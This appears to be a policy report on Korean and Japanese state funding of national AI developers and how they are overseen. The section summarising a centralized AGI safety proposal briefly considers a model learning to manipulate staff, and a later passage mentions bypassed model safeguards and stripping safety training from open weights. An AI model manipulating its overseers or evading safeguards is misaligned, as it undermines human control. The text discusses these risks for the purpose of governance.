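The ministry said the tournament narrowed the gap with the best foreign models, but the gap remained large. When Motif scored 47, the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored between 61 and 63. Motif therefore reached about three-quarters of the top score, short of the 95 percent target, which would have required about 60 points.

Officials were already considering a different approach. In July the press reported a plan to spend 5 trillion won and buy 10,000 GPUs. The ministry replied that nothing had been settled, but said support for frontier AI should be selective and concentrated, according to 이데일리's *과기부 “5조원·GPU 1만개는 너무 앞선 얘기…프론티어 AI 위해 선택과 집중 필요* (2026). The ministry said at the August briefing that it was considering backing a single entity. By late September the press was asking whether the third round would happen, and the science minister,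 Bae Kyung-hoon, promised on Facebook that it would.

The ministry attributes the change to the pace of AI progress abroad, especially since Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon replied that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the tournament began. "What was lacking was our strategy," Han wrote (quoted in Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Han has a point, since a target tied to the latest foreign models was always likely to become more expensive. But the ministry also changed a failing plan after a year, which critics of industrial policy say governments cannot do.

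Ryu presented the new frontier project on 2 October. The government would invest 4.7 trillion won in equity. More than four-fifths of this, about 3.9 trillion, would pay for importing 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs, and 0.8 trillion would pay for training data. The firms would have to raise matching private funds. The government had not decided which companies would lead the work or whether to put the money into a special purpose company, a firm created only for this project.

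The ministry chose equity so that the public could share in any returns, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Taking equity reasonably addresses one weakness of grants. The companies that advised Ryu to concentrate resources are well informed but not impartial, because they are among the most likely to receive them.

Ryu called it unrealistic to aim for parity with the richest American companies. The goal is a model close to the best Chinese open models, which anyone can download, but the ministry has not yet set a numerical target. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University said the government should first state clearly what it wants to achieve, since next year's frontier will differ from today's. Choi also warned against paying twice for the same data. The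 lack of a target makes it harder to plan and to hold a firm to account. If the government buys shares in a firm before defining success, the firm can later argue that whatever it built was good enough.

The two tournament finalists will still get 1,000 GPUs each throughout 2027, and they can choose between joining the frontier project and adapting their models for particular industries. The frontier project is also open to companies that did not take part in the tournament, including start-ups, but the ministry is considering whether to give the finalists priority. It wants to honour the expectations it created, but Ryu said this must not distort how the government distributes its resources.

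The timetable makes this harder. The ministry planned to invite bids in December, two months before naming the finalists, and to start choosing recipients in February. One expert who had judged the tournament told 이 that this order was bound to confuse the companies. Each team has to decide whether to prepare a bid, and with which partners, before it knows whether it has won the priority that the bid may depend on.

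### The dispute in parliament

At the National Assembly's annual audit of the science ministry on 6 October, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha challenged the frontier project, asking who had decided to invest so much money, and where. Bae answered that he had proposed the project himself and discussed it with the presidential office and the finance authorities. But the plan was still at the ideas stage, and officials had not written up the minutes of some meetings, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*.

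Park returned to the subject on 23 October, warning of a monopoly privilege. Of the 16 trillion won in question, the government would provide 5 trillion and private investors 11 trillion. Park also asked whether the government would pressure companies to contribute their share, and why it was withholding a draft budget that the ministry had reportedly submitted on 29 May.

Bae said the project was not a presidential order. The ministry had handed over every formal record, but some meetings had no minutes. The finance authorities objected to releasing the draft because no government had given parliament such a document before. Park's office could still come and read the draft.

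Bae said the ministry had first considered giving the frontier work to the tournament's two winners, but had switched to a separate open call and equity to avoid accusations of favouritism.

An open call lets outsiders bid, but its value depends on the criteria. If the rules require bidders to have already trained a very large model, or to bring trillions of won in private money, only a few Korean companies will qualify. Giving the finalists priority would restore part of the original plan.

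Park belongs to the opposition and had good reason to make the project look bad, but the minister confirmed that the minutes were missing. Their absence is only weak evidence for the prediction that a government discloses less about a firm in which it has staked money and prestige, because Korean budgeting is often secretive even when no champion is involved. 조 (2026) reports in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'* that after the final budget vote, a smaller party complained that negotiators had settled disputed items, covering far more than AI, in meetings without a stenographic record.

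Bae also told the audit that failure of the frontier project could seriously affect the national economy and industry, so the ministry would make sure it succeeded. Ministers often talk this way about their plans, but an investor who believes Bae will expect the government to pay again if the first 4.7 trillion won runs out. A soft budget constraint begins with that expectation, before any firm has made a loss.

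The size of the private contribution would also affect how much control the government gets. If the government invests 5 trillion of 16 trillion won on the same terms as everyone else, it will hold about 31 percent of the shares. Korean company law requires two-thirds of the votes cast for major changes such as amending a company's articles, so the government could not block such a change alone if every shareholder voted. If private investors only matched its investment, it would hold half the shares and could block any resolution. It could also negotiate special rights that do not depend on its shareholding. The ministry has published no terms, so the private privilege Park warned about and the opposite concern, a company run by the state, are both still possible.

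### The budget of December 2026

The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*). The science ministry's AI spending stayed at the 9.4 trillion won the government proposed in September, about 85 percent more than in 2026. This is nearly a third of the ministry's 29.7 trillion won budget (박, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*).

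The funding for a top-level model also remained. 김 put it at 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and training people. The September plan set aside 3.85 trillion won for GPUs, 0.8 trillion for data and 25 billion for talent, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. These add up to 4.675 trillion, so the difference between 김's figure and the 4.7 trillion announced earlier is probably due to rounding.

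The ministry had planned to invite bids as soon as the budget passed. 김's account of the budget, published the next day, mentions no call for bids, so the contest probably had not opened by then. Korea therefore has the money for a favoured lab but has not chosen one, and the rules that will determine whether it backs one lab or several are still unwritten.

The equity will come from a new Future Response Fund. The government is filling it with 162.3 trillion won of tax revenue above the ten-year trend, most of it from a boom in chip sales, according to 김 (2026), in *[2027 예산안]총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설*. Taxes on an earlier generation of national champions are therefore helping to fund the next. The fund is also supposed to support public spending when tax revenue falls. If chip sales slump just as the frontier project needs a second investment, the project will have to compete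 for the fund's money with other spending that taxes no longer cover. That would make a refusal to invest more believable than it was in the 1970s, when officials could tell banks to lend.

Parliament also tightened its control over the fund. It cut the fund's planned 2027 spending from 45.4 to 39 trillion won, apparently leaving the AI total intact, and reduced the share of the plan that the fund can change by itself from 30 to 20 percent. A minister who wants to rescue the project will be somewhat less able to do so without asking lawmakers.

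Some people who want the government to spend on AI were also uneasy about the budget. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the AI company ThinkforBL, told 김 that the government should correct gaps in support caused by uneven distribution of the money. Ko Byoung-chul, the computer scientist at Keimyung University who wants the state to be the first customer of Korean AI firms, proposed that the ministry publish its rules for allocating GPUs early and reserve some for small companies and university labs. Such a reserve would do little for competition at the frontier, where a few hundred chips are not enough, but it could keep more people in Korea able to build and examine AI models.

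### The Public Growth Fund

The science ministry controls only part of the state's money for AI. The Public Growth Fund, which combines public and private money, started in late 2025 and plans to invest 150 trillion won over five years in AI, batteries, biotechnology and other industries. It had provided over 8 trillion won to AI-related firms by November 2026 and plans to provide more than 10 trillion in 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026). The amount planned for 2027 is more than twice the government's planned stake in the frontier project.

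Its largest approval in November went to Hyundai, as described by 도 (2026), in *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인*. Hyundai has set up a special purpose company that will buy about 20,000 GPUs and rent them to Hyundai, Kia and other companies in the group, which will use them for self-driving cars and robots. The money comes from three sources:

| | Equity (billion won) | Low-interest loans (billion won) |
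|---|---|---|
| State fund for strategic industries | 216 | 1,000 |
| Hyundai companies | 224.8 | – |
| Private lenders | – | 763.3 |

The state supplies about 55 percent of the total but slightly less than half of the equity, so Hyundai keeps control. Much of the package is directed credit in the old sense, because the loans are cheap and a public body chose the borrower. Private lenders also lent, as they did when the Japan Development Bank approved a loan to a steelmaker. The main difference is that Hyundai has also put its own money at risk and would lose it first if the company failed.

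The same round included a loan of 1.1 trillion won to Korean Air for drones and other new aircraft, and 400 billion won of equity for a fuel-cell business owned by the country's largest shipbuilding group. A small game developer received 95 billion won through an intermediate fund. Large groups have large projects, so this pattern alone doesn't show that officials prefer them. But the Financial Services Commission, the regulator that oversees the fund, reports its progress partly as a percentage of an annual goal of 30 trillion won in approvals. Officials can reach that goal more easily by funding a few large groups than many start-ups.

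Other programmes spread support more widely. The science ministry has set aside 250 billion won for a service that will give the whole population access to chatbots based on Korean models. It chose three groups, led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT, to run the service. The budget covers renting about 2,000 B200 chips, which officials expect to serve 10 million people a day. Kakao had failed to win a place in the tournament but could still receive public money. Ko worries that chatbots the government builds itself could take customers from private firms.

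### How concentrated the support could become

A calculation with the HHI, the sum of squared percentage shares, shows how far the frontier project could change the distribution of subsidised chips. Three teams with 1,000 GPUs each have a third of the chips each, so the index is 3,333. Suppose that one lab outside the tournament then wins all 10,000 of the frontier project's GPUs, while the two finalists keep 1,000 each. The shares are 83.3, 8.3 and 8.3 percent, and the index is

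83.3² + 8.3² + 8.3² ≈ 7,083

This is a hypothetical case. The ministry has not chosen a recipient, and it may divide the chips among several companies.

| Who receives the GPUs | HHI |
|---|---|
| Three teams with 1,000 each | 3,333 |
| Two finalists with 1,000 each | 5,000 |
| One lab with 10,000, two finalists with 1,000 each | 7,083 |
| One finalist with 10,000, the other with 1,000 | 8,347 |
| One joint company of both finalists, with everything | 10,000 |
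| One lab with 10,000, two finalists with 1,000 each, Hyundai with 20,000 | 4,902 |

The last row shows how much the result depends on what one counts. Including Hyundai's chips lowers the index by more than 2,000 points, but Hyundai is buying them for cars and robots, so they wouldn't give a ministry another chatbot supplier. The index for language models should therefore exclude them, though an index for state-supported computing in Korea should include them.

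The figures also treat all chips as equal. The tournament's teams use B200s, while the frontier project would use the newer and faster Vera Rubin generation, so the real concentration of computing power would be higher than 7,083. But large companies such as LG and SK Telecom can buy chips with their own money, which would lower the concentration.

These numbers also don't measure market power, which depends on what alternatives the lab's customers have. A high figure does show that the government would have few alternatives if it wanted to punish the lab. In the example with 10,000 and 1,000 GPUs, the government would still have two other domestic developers, but probably neither could finish the frontier lab's work.

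### Noetra

Japan has come closer than Korea to backing a single developer. In June 2026 the industry ministry selected Noetra to develop a domestic foundation model, with support of up to 1 trillion yen over five years. The first year's share is 387.3 billion yen, and the rest depends on the company meeting conditions in stages.

The ministry disciplines Noetra mainly by paying in stages. Almost 39 percent of the maximum goes out in the first year, which leaves 612.7 billion yen, or about 153 billion a year on average, that the ministry can withhold later. Front-loading makes sense if Noetra has to buy its computing equipment before it can train anything. But by the time the ministry makes its first serious decision, it will have spent a great deal and, because it chose only one company, will have no second recipient to turn to. Like Dewatripont and Maskin's bank, it may then be tempted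 to continue even if the results are poor.

Noetra has 44 investors, including companies that compete with one another in AI, but it is the programme's only recipient. The programme's HHI by recipient is therefore 10,000, the maximum. An HHI based on ownership would be only about 227 if the investors held equal shares, though they may not, and SoftBank leads the company. Describing the programme by its number of participants would make it look much less concentrated than it is.

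AI developers that own shares in a rival may also compete with it less. Suppose a developer owns 10 percent of Noetra and could win from it a customer worth 100 million yen in profit. The developer would gain 100 million yen but lose 10 million through its shares, so it still has a good reason to try. With a 50 percent stake, its net gain would be only 50 million. Noetra has 44 investors, so most stakes are probably small and this effect should be weak. A more serious possibility is that competitors who meet as shareholders will learn each other's plans, or will leave large models to Noetra and stop trying to build their own.

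Japan's earlier programmes offer two precedents for Noetra. The chip makers in the VLSI project went on competing for customers, while the manufacturers behind the YS-11 left design and sales to the company they jointly owned. Which precedent Noetra follows depends on whether its participants keep their own models and sales teams. A firm that only invests and waits for the result resembles the aircraft makers, but one that competes to sell products based on Noetra's technology is closer to the chip makers.

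Because the investors can refuse later funding, they could also restrain the ministry, but only if they invested because they expected a profit. A company that bought a small stake to stay on good terms with the ministry will probably invest a little more for the same reason.

### Buying from several suppliers

The Digital Agency, which is responsible for the Japanese government's shared computer systems, is testing AI from three suppliers instead of committing to one. Because the agency is a customer, it can give all three the same work and see whose model officials find useful. If one supplier fails or raises its price, the agency can give that supplier's work to the other two.

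The sums are much smaller than Noetra's support, too small for any supplier to fund a frontier model, and a trial does not commit the agency to buying anything. But government orders affect market power in a way that research money does not, because they determine which firms gain experience with public-sector work and which systems officials get used to. The agency could later buy only from Noetra, which would then have government sales as well as state funding, or it could keep several suppliers, in which case Noetra would have to win over at least some of the agency's users.

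Japan benefits from having different bodies sponsor and buy AI. The industry ministry needs Noetra to succeed, while the Digital Agency mainly needs software that works, and can embarrass the ministry by choosing another company's. Korea has less of this separation. Its science ministry runs the tournament, plans the frontier investment and pays for the public chatbot service. The ministry would have to choose between a good service and support for its own champion only if another company's model turned out to be better, but that is when an independent buyer is useful.

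### China's small stakes

China offers a third model, in which the state often holds only a small share of a private technology company. In 2021 a firm backed by a state internet fund took a 1 percent stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. ByteDance owns TikTok and develops some of China's leading AI models. The state gained a say in the company for almost no money, and would lose very little if the business failed.

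State investors also buy larger stakes to help AI developers grow, but the money often comes from several governments at once. In March 2025, for example, investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu each invested in Zhipu, a Beijing developer of language models. Each city wants the company to bring jobs and business, and each can refuse to invest again, so they are a little like the separate banks in Dewatripont and Maskin's model. However, the central government can still press all of them to agree.

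The size of a government's stake is a poor guide to its influence. With 1 percent of the shares and a director on the board, China's government can learn what a company is planning and object to it. Korea's government could invest 5 trillion won and get less influence than that if it chooses the firm before settling what rights its shares will carry.

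## Who oversees the state-backed AI developers

The Korean ministry that pays for the country's AI tournament also enforces its AI law. Japan's AI law has no penalties, so the industry ministry's main leverage over Noetra is the funding it has not yet paid. Both countries have an AI safety institute, but neither is fully separate from the bodies that build or fund the models.

### Korea's AI Basic Act

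Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its purpose clause, translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), includes both protecting human rights and strengthening national competitiveness. The Act also puts support for start-ups and data centres in one chapter and safety duties in the next, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of articles (2026).

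Under Article 32, developers of the most capable models must themselves identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science minister, according to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*.

The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists three conditions a system must meet for these duties to apply. It must have been trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, use state-of-the-art technology, and be capable of broadly affecting people's fundamental rights. When the law took effect, the government believed that no model in the world qualified, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

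A rough calculation shows how far Korea's own models are from the threshold. Suppose each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a little under half the rated speed of Nvidia's B200. The time needed to reach the threshold is then

- 1,000 chips: 10²⁶ / (1,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁸ seconds, or about three years and two months
- 10,000 chips: 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months

A tournament team that trains for six months on its 1,000 state-supplied chips gets only about a sixth of the way to the Article 32 threshold, though some teams also have chips of their own. The frontier project could pass the threshold in its first year, so Article 32 may apply to a Korean developer for the first time just after the government has bought shares in it.

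ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) calls computing thresholds blunt and argues for oversight based on how systems perform. A well-designed model can be dangerous even if it uses less computing power than the threshold. But a developer would find it harder to dispute a count of operations than a judgement about fundamental rights.

The law also exempts AI for security or national defence, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. 안 reported that Ryu Je-myung, the vice science minister, in October described the planned frontier model as a national security and strategic asset. A military version of the model could therefore be exempt even if a version for hospitals were covered.

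### Orders, fines and the grace period

The science minister can investigate a developer and order it to suspend or correct a service. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won (about $21,000), according to Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*. The government plans to invest more than 150,000 times the maximum fine in the frontier project.

Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) notes that the ministry can order a service suspended if the service threatens safety, a power that matters much more than the fine. The ministry could also threaten to withhold chips from a company it supports, and losing them would hurt the company far more than the fine would. The ministry therefore has more power over its own champion than over a foreign developer, but also more reason not to use that power.

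For at least the first year, the ministry has deferred investigations and fines except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, this grace period also covers corrective orders. IAPP's critical article *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". New laws are often enforced lightly at first, and the grace period also helps foreign companies, so it is weak evidence of favouritism towards Korean ones.

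The grace period could end in late January 2027, though officials have said they may extend it. The ministry planned to open the contest for the frontier money as soon as parliament approved the budget in December. The ministry may therefore have to decide how strictly to enforce the law while choosing a company to invest in.

Much of the detail is still missing. In *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*, Haggard and McKinney (2026) expect the ministry to be drafting notices and safety guidelines into 2027, including what a safety evaluation must cover. They think Korea and Japan could nonetheless produce working models of AI governance for other countries. They warn that safety proposals that look like outside constraints will struggle against both governments' plans for domestic AI, and advise presenting safety as a way to help exports. That may work for tests that foreign customers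 value, but it offers little help when a test would delay the product.

Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, Korean lawmakers proposed nine bills to amend the law, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One, from the opposition lawmaker Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. The power to designate models could close the gap below the computing threshold, but if the science ministry held that power, it would be deciding whether its own champion was dangerous.

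### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September, according to the OECD. It sets no computing threshold, requires no licences and imposes no fines. Under the law, companies that develop or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025). The government must write guidelines, study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. Other laws, such as privacy laws, still apply to AI developers.

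Japan's light oversight is deliberate. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* gives the aim of making Japan the "friendliest country to develop and utilize AI". Guidelines are also easier to revise than statutes, which is useful when the technology changes every few months.

After the war, companies followed MITI's guidance partly because MITI controlled foreign currency and technology licences. METI, its successor, has similar leverage over Noetra because it can withhold later payments, but it has no such leverage over AI developers that take no public money. Japan could therefore have more control over Noetra than over its rivals, but METI would exercise that control as a sponsor.

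The law also created a headquarters for AI strategy. The prime minister chairs it, and every other minister, including METI's, is a member. The Cabinet Office runs its daily work, which gives the headquarters some distance from METI. But it coordinates policy and can only ask companies to cooperate.

### Who does what

| Role | Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the developers | Science ministry | METI |
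| Pays them | Science ministry | METI |
| Tests AI for safety | AI Safety Institute, inside the research institute ETRI | AI Safety Institute, inside an agency under METI |
| Buys AI for public use | Science ministry (public chatbots) and other public bodies | Digital Agency and other public bodies |
| Can stop a service under the AI law | Science ministry | Nobody |

Korea's science ministry appears in four of the five rows and has influence over the other. The minister also sets up the AI Safety Institute, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Since 21 July 2026, an amendment to the AI Basic Act has required public bodies to give priority consideration to AI products and services in their purchasing, as 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported. The same law now promotes sales of AI and regulates its safety.

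The Korea Development Bank will provide a check from outside the ministry by reviewing the finances of the frontier investment. But the bank is also state-owned, and it failed to stop years of hidden losses at Daewoo's former shipyard.

ETRI, the government-funded research institute that hosts the AI Safety Institute, had a more direct conflict. Safety institute staff use ETRI e-mail addresses, as two of them do in *AI 안전의 개념과 범위* by 유, 노 and 조. In August 2025 ETRI joined the tournament as a member of NC AI's team. It said it was training a model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, using data and chips from two other state agencies. The safety institute would have embarrassed its own host by finding a serious fault in that model, and helped it by finding one in a competitor's.

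The ministry ended this conflict when it eliminated NC AI in January 2026. The conflict could arise again if ETRI joined a bid for the frontier project.

Japan's AI Safety Institute belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which METI oversees, though several other ministries help direct the institute. Haggard and McKinney report that the institute now tests frontier models and that the government plans to expand it. If it found a dangerous flaw in Noetra's model, the finding would come from an agency of the ministry that chose Noetra. METI had a similar arrangement with its nuclear inspectors before the Fukushima accident.

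Institutes that test AI commonly belong to government departments that also promote technology companies, as they do in the United States and Britain. But neither of those two departments has put most of its support for AI models into one developer, so a bad test result would embarrass it less than it would embarrass a department that had.

### Officials from competing companies

Bae Kyung-hoon ran LG AI Research before becoming Korea's science minister in July 2025. His ministry chose LG's team for the tournament the following month, and the team has passed both elimination rounds. Ha Jung-woo, President Lee Jae-myung's first senior secretary for AI, came from Naver Cloud, another of the original five teams.

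These appointments are understandable, because few people in Korea have led the development of a large AI model, and most of them have worked for one of a few companies. But the appointments still give competitors reason to doubt the selection. Korea's general conflict-of-interest law requires officials to declare dealings with recent employers. The AI Basic Act also sets out when members of the presidential AI council must step aside, but the ministry, not the council, chooses the teams.

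Connections to the state did not guarantee survival. The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud despite its connection to the president's office, and NC AI despite the state research institute on its team. Connections may still have helped in closer decisions. Naver Cloud's elimination is weak evidence against this, because the company had broken an important rule and would have been hard to save. An outsider would need each judge's scores, and a record of who recused themselves, to rule out favouritism.

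### Where safety enters the decisions

In August 2026 the ministry scored teams on benchmarks, expert reviews and user ratings. It gave no separate safety score, although the experts may have considered safety and some benchmarks can measure it. A team with a weak safety record could therefore win if its model was capable and pleasant to use.

The next round may be similar. Choi Dong-won, the ministry's director for AI infrastructure policy, said in October that the basic goal was to obtain excellent AI models and that the ministry was considering which evaluation method would best help the country's AI industry. At the same briefing, Ryu took questions about who would receive the frontier money. The published exchange covers fairness, scale and foreign investment, but not safety.

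Public accounts of Noetra's staged payments do not mention a safety test either. METI could easily add one, since it already has to decide whether each stage went well enough to continue funding. Someone else would need to run the test, because Noetra's engineers and METI's officials would both want the next payment to go ahead.

Korea's tournament teams have published the weights of their models. Haggard and McKinney point out that anyone can copy such a model and remove its safety training, and that nobody can recall it. If the science ministry later found a danger, its suspension order would stop the company's own service but not the copies. ITIF wants the law to give the safety institute a role after release. That would help with services that a company runs itself, but the important test of a model with published weights has to happen before release.

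Neither government has said publicly who would have to approve the release of a state-funded frontier model, or what would happen if its safety institute objected. Korea has also not said whether its shares in the frontier company would let it see test results or vote on a release. Officials may settle these questions in confidential contracts, in which case parliament and the public would not know whether anyone had broken the rules.

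### Seven safeguards for a government project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes safety features the US government could include from the start if it brought the development of human-level AI into one project under its control. It takes no position on whether doing so would be wise. Its proposals draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Such interviews can gather good ideas but cannot show whether they would work, and experts in AI safety are more likely than most people to expect serious danger.

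| Safeguard | What the project would do | Nearest equivalent in Korea or Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of dangers | Report at set intervals, after large increases in computing power and when listed abilities appear; protect staff who object | Korea's Article 32 reports, above the threshold |
| Power to pause | Let any technical employee halt training; require a safety argument before each new stage | Tournament rounds and staged payments, with no published safety condition |
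| Expert board | Give independent experts legal power to approve or refuse major steps | None announced |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have one team check the safety work and another estimate the risk | Safety institutes, with no published power to block a model |
| Planning for foreign crises | Track rivals and prepare for theft, threats or a foreign breakthrough | None announced for the programmes |
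| Verification research | Develop ways to check that countries obey AI treaties | Both safety institutes belong to an international network |
| Limits on automated research | Cap how far AI may speed up its own development | None announced |

The most unusual proposal would let one employee stop a training run by contacting a designated colleague. The project would keep that colleague away from the model in case the model had learned to manipulate people. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior managers and finally the board. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker can stop the production line. Because an employee could abuse the power to sabotage the project, the report also considers letting staff only request a pause, but that could be too slow in an emergency.

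To continue after each checkpoint, the technical team would have to convince more than a simple majority of the board that the next stage was safe. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which an inspector has to show that something is dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet make a complete safety argument for models much more advanced than today's, so following the rules would probably mean long delays. A ministry that had promised to catch up with foreign labs would find those delays very hard to accept.

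Several of the safeguards would operate inside the project. An internal audit team can find problems early, but it is not external oversight if the project's leaders can dismiss it or ignore its findings. The board comes closer to external oversight, because Congress would give it legal authority over the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing its members the way the United States chooses those of its nuclear safety boards. The president nominates experts, the Senate confirms them, and no party may hold more than three of the five seats.

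Korea and Japan do not need every measure on the list. A lab that hopes to match the best Chinese open models has little need to plan for nuclear threats from a rival it has overtaken. But both programmes could use a small share of their budgets to set up protected channels for staff who object and an expert body that can refuse a release. Limits on automated research also matter if the labs use AI for much of their own development. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that if AI made development 30 times faster, human reviewers might need to do at least 30 times as much work to keep up.

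### How Washington stopped two models

A government can restrain a leading lab without any of these safeguards. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic had built the models with private money, so the government had no investment of its own to write off.

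Officials acted quickly but without a settled procedure. Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way around the safeguards on one of the models, Fable 5. The government gave no evidence or details, according to The Cairo Review. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted officials to the problem, which Anthropic thought was too limited to justify a broad restriction. Cloud companies, intelligence agencies and the White House appear to have improvised the decision, and it remained unclear who had the authority to make it.

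Earlier in 2026 the government had also clashed with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. There is no proof that this dispute influenced the June order. But officials did not publish their evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government was responding to a real danger, punishing a difficult supplier or both.

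An independent regulator would have had to apply a known standard, give reasons and defend them if the company appealed. Those requirements protect companies from arbitrary orders and the public from arbitrary leniency. An official who isn't bound by them can stop a model or let one through without explanation, and people outside the government may not find out.

Korea's science minister could order a similar suspension under the AI Basic Act, with a clearer legal basis than the American officials seem to have had. After the frontier investment, though, the state would bear part of the resulting loss, and the minister would have to explain to parliament the suspension of a project that the ministry had promised to make succeed.

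## How AI labs differ from steel and chip makers

The Japanese and Korean champions mostly made physical goods in large, fixed plants. An AI lab makes software that customers can use from anywhere, and trains it on imported chips. The table shows whether each difference strengthens or weakens the two predictions for a favoured lab: lasting market power at home and weak oversight.

| Feature | Steel or chip maker | AI lab | Lasting market power | Weak oversight |
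|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' alternatives | Imports, which tariffs can keep out | Foreign services and free downloads | Weaker, unless the state restricts them | Slightly weaker |
| Cost of entry | Very high | Low for a good model, very high for a frontier one | Weaker below the frontier | Slightly weaker |
| Life of the main assets | Decades for a mill, less for chip-making tools | Years for GPUs, months for a model | Weaker | Weaker if the GPUs can move to another lab |
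| Key supplier | Several for steel, sometimes one for chip makers | Nvidia | Weaker | Little effect |
| Expert staff | Tied to large plants | Few and mobile | Stronger if one lab employs most of them | Mixed |
| Test of performance | Export sales | Benchmarks and panels | Stronger | Stronger |
| Harm from failure | Mostly local and physical | Can spread by copying and cross borders | No effect | Stronger |
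| Government's own use | Buys the product | May run defence and administration on it | Stronger | Stronger, unless security agencies test hard |

### Customers can go elsewhere

A Korean office that dislikes the national AI model can subscribe to an American one the same day. It can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and run it on its own computers.

The foreign models also score higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The August scores below come from *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* (서, 2026) and the science ministry's announcement. The later scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

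| Model | Country | August 2026 version | Version 5, October and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | United States | 63 | – |
| Motif 3 | Korea | 47 | – |
| Upstage's Solar Open 2 | Korea | 37 | – |
| SK Telecom's A.X-K2 | Korea | 35 | – |
| LG's K-Exaone 2.0 | Korea | 31 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | United States | – | 65 |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | – | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | – | 46 |
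| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 | China | – | 32 |

The two columns use different tests, so a 47 in August can't be compared directly with a 47 in October. Artificial Analysis also says the index is mainly in English, so it may undervalue a model that is unusually good at Korean.

The free alternatives look better on some measures than on others. The AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, found that on cybersecurity tasks, recent Chinese open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, a smaller lag than in most of 2025. But on version 5 of the index, the best open-weight model trailed the leader by 12 points, compared with 3 on the previous version. The developer of that model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had not yet released its weights, and the best models that customers could download scored 32.

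This matters a great deal for Korea, because its frontier project aims for a model close to the best Chinese open ones. If it succeeds, its customers will have a free alternative of similar quality. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital can run a Chinese model for 10 million won a month and would pay another 2 million for the champion's model because it handles Korean better. The champion can charge at most 12 million. If a security rule bans the Chinese model, and an American service of the same quality costs 25 million, the champion can charge up to 27 million without improving anything. There may be good security reasons for such a ban, but it would still give the champion market power.

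Foreign governments and companies could also remove the alternatives to a domestic champion. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, point to Washington's temporary ban on Fable 5 and its delays of other models. They think American labs may eventually stop selling direct access to their most capable systems. Licences for open models are also becoming stricter. For example, a company that earns more than $20 million a year from hosting models needs a separate agreement with the Chinese developer Moonshot to offer Kimi K3. These risks are a good reason to want a domestic model, but they also mean a domestic champion could gain power over its customers even if its own government did nothing to restrict competition.

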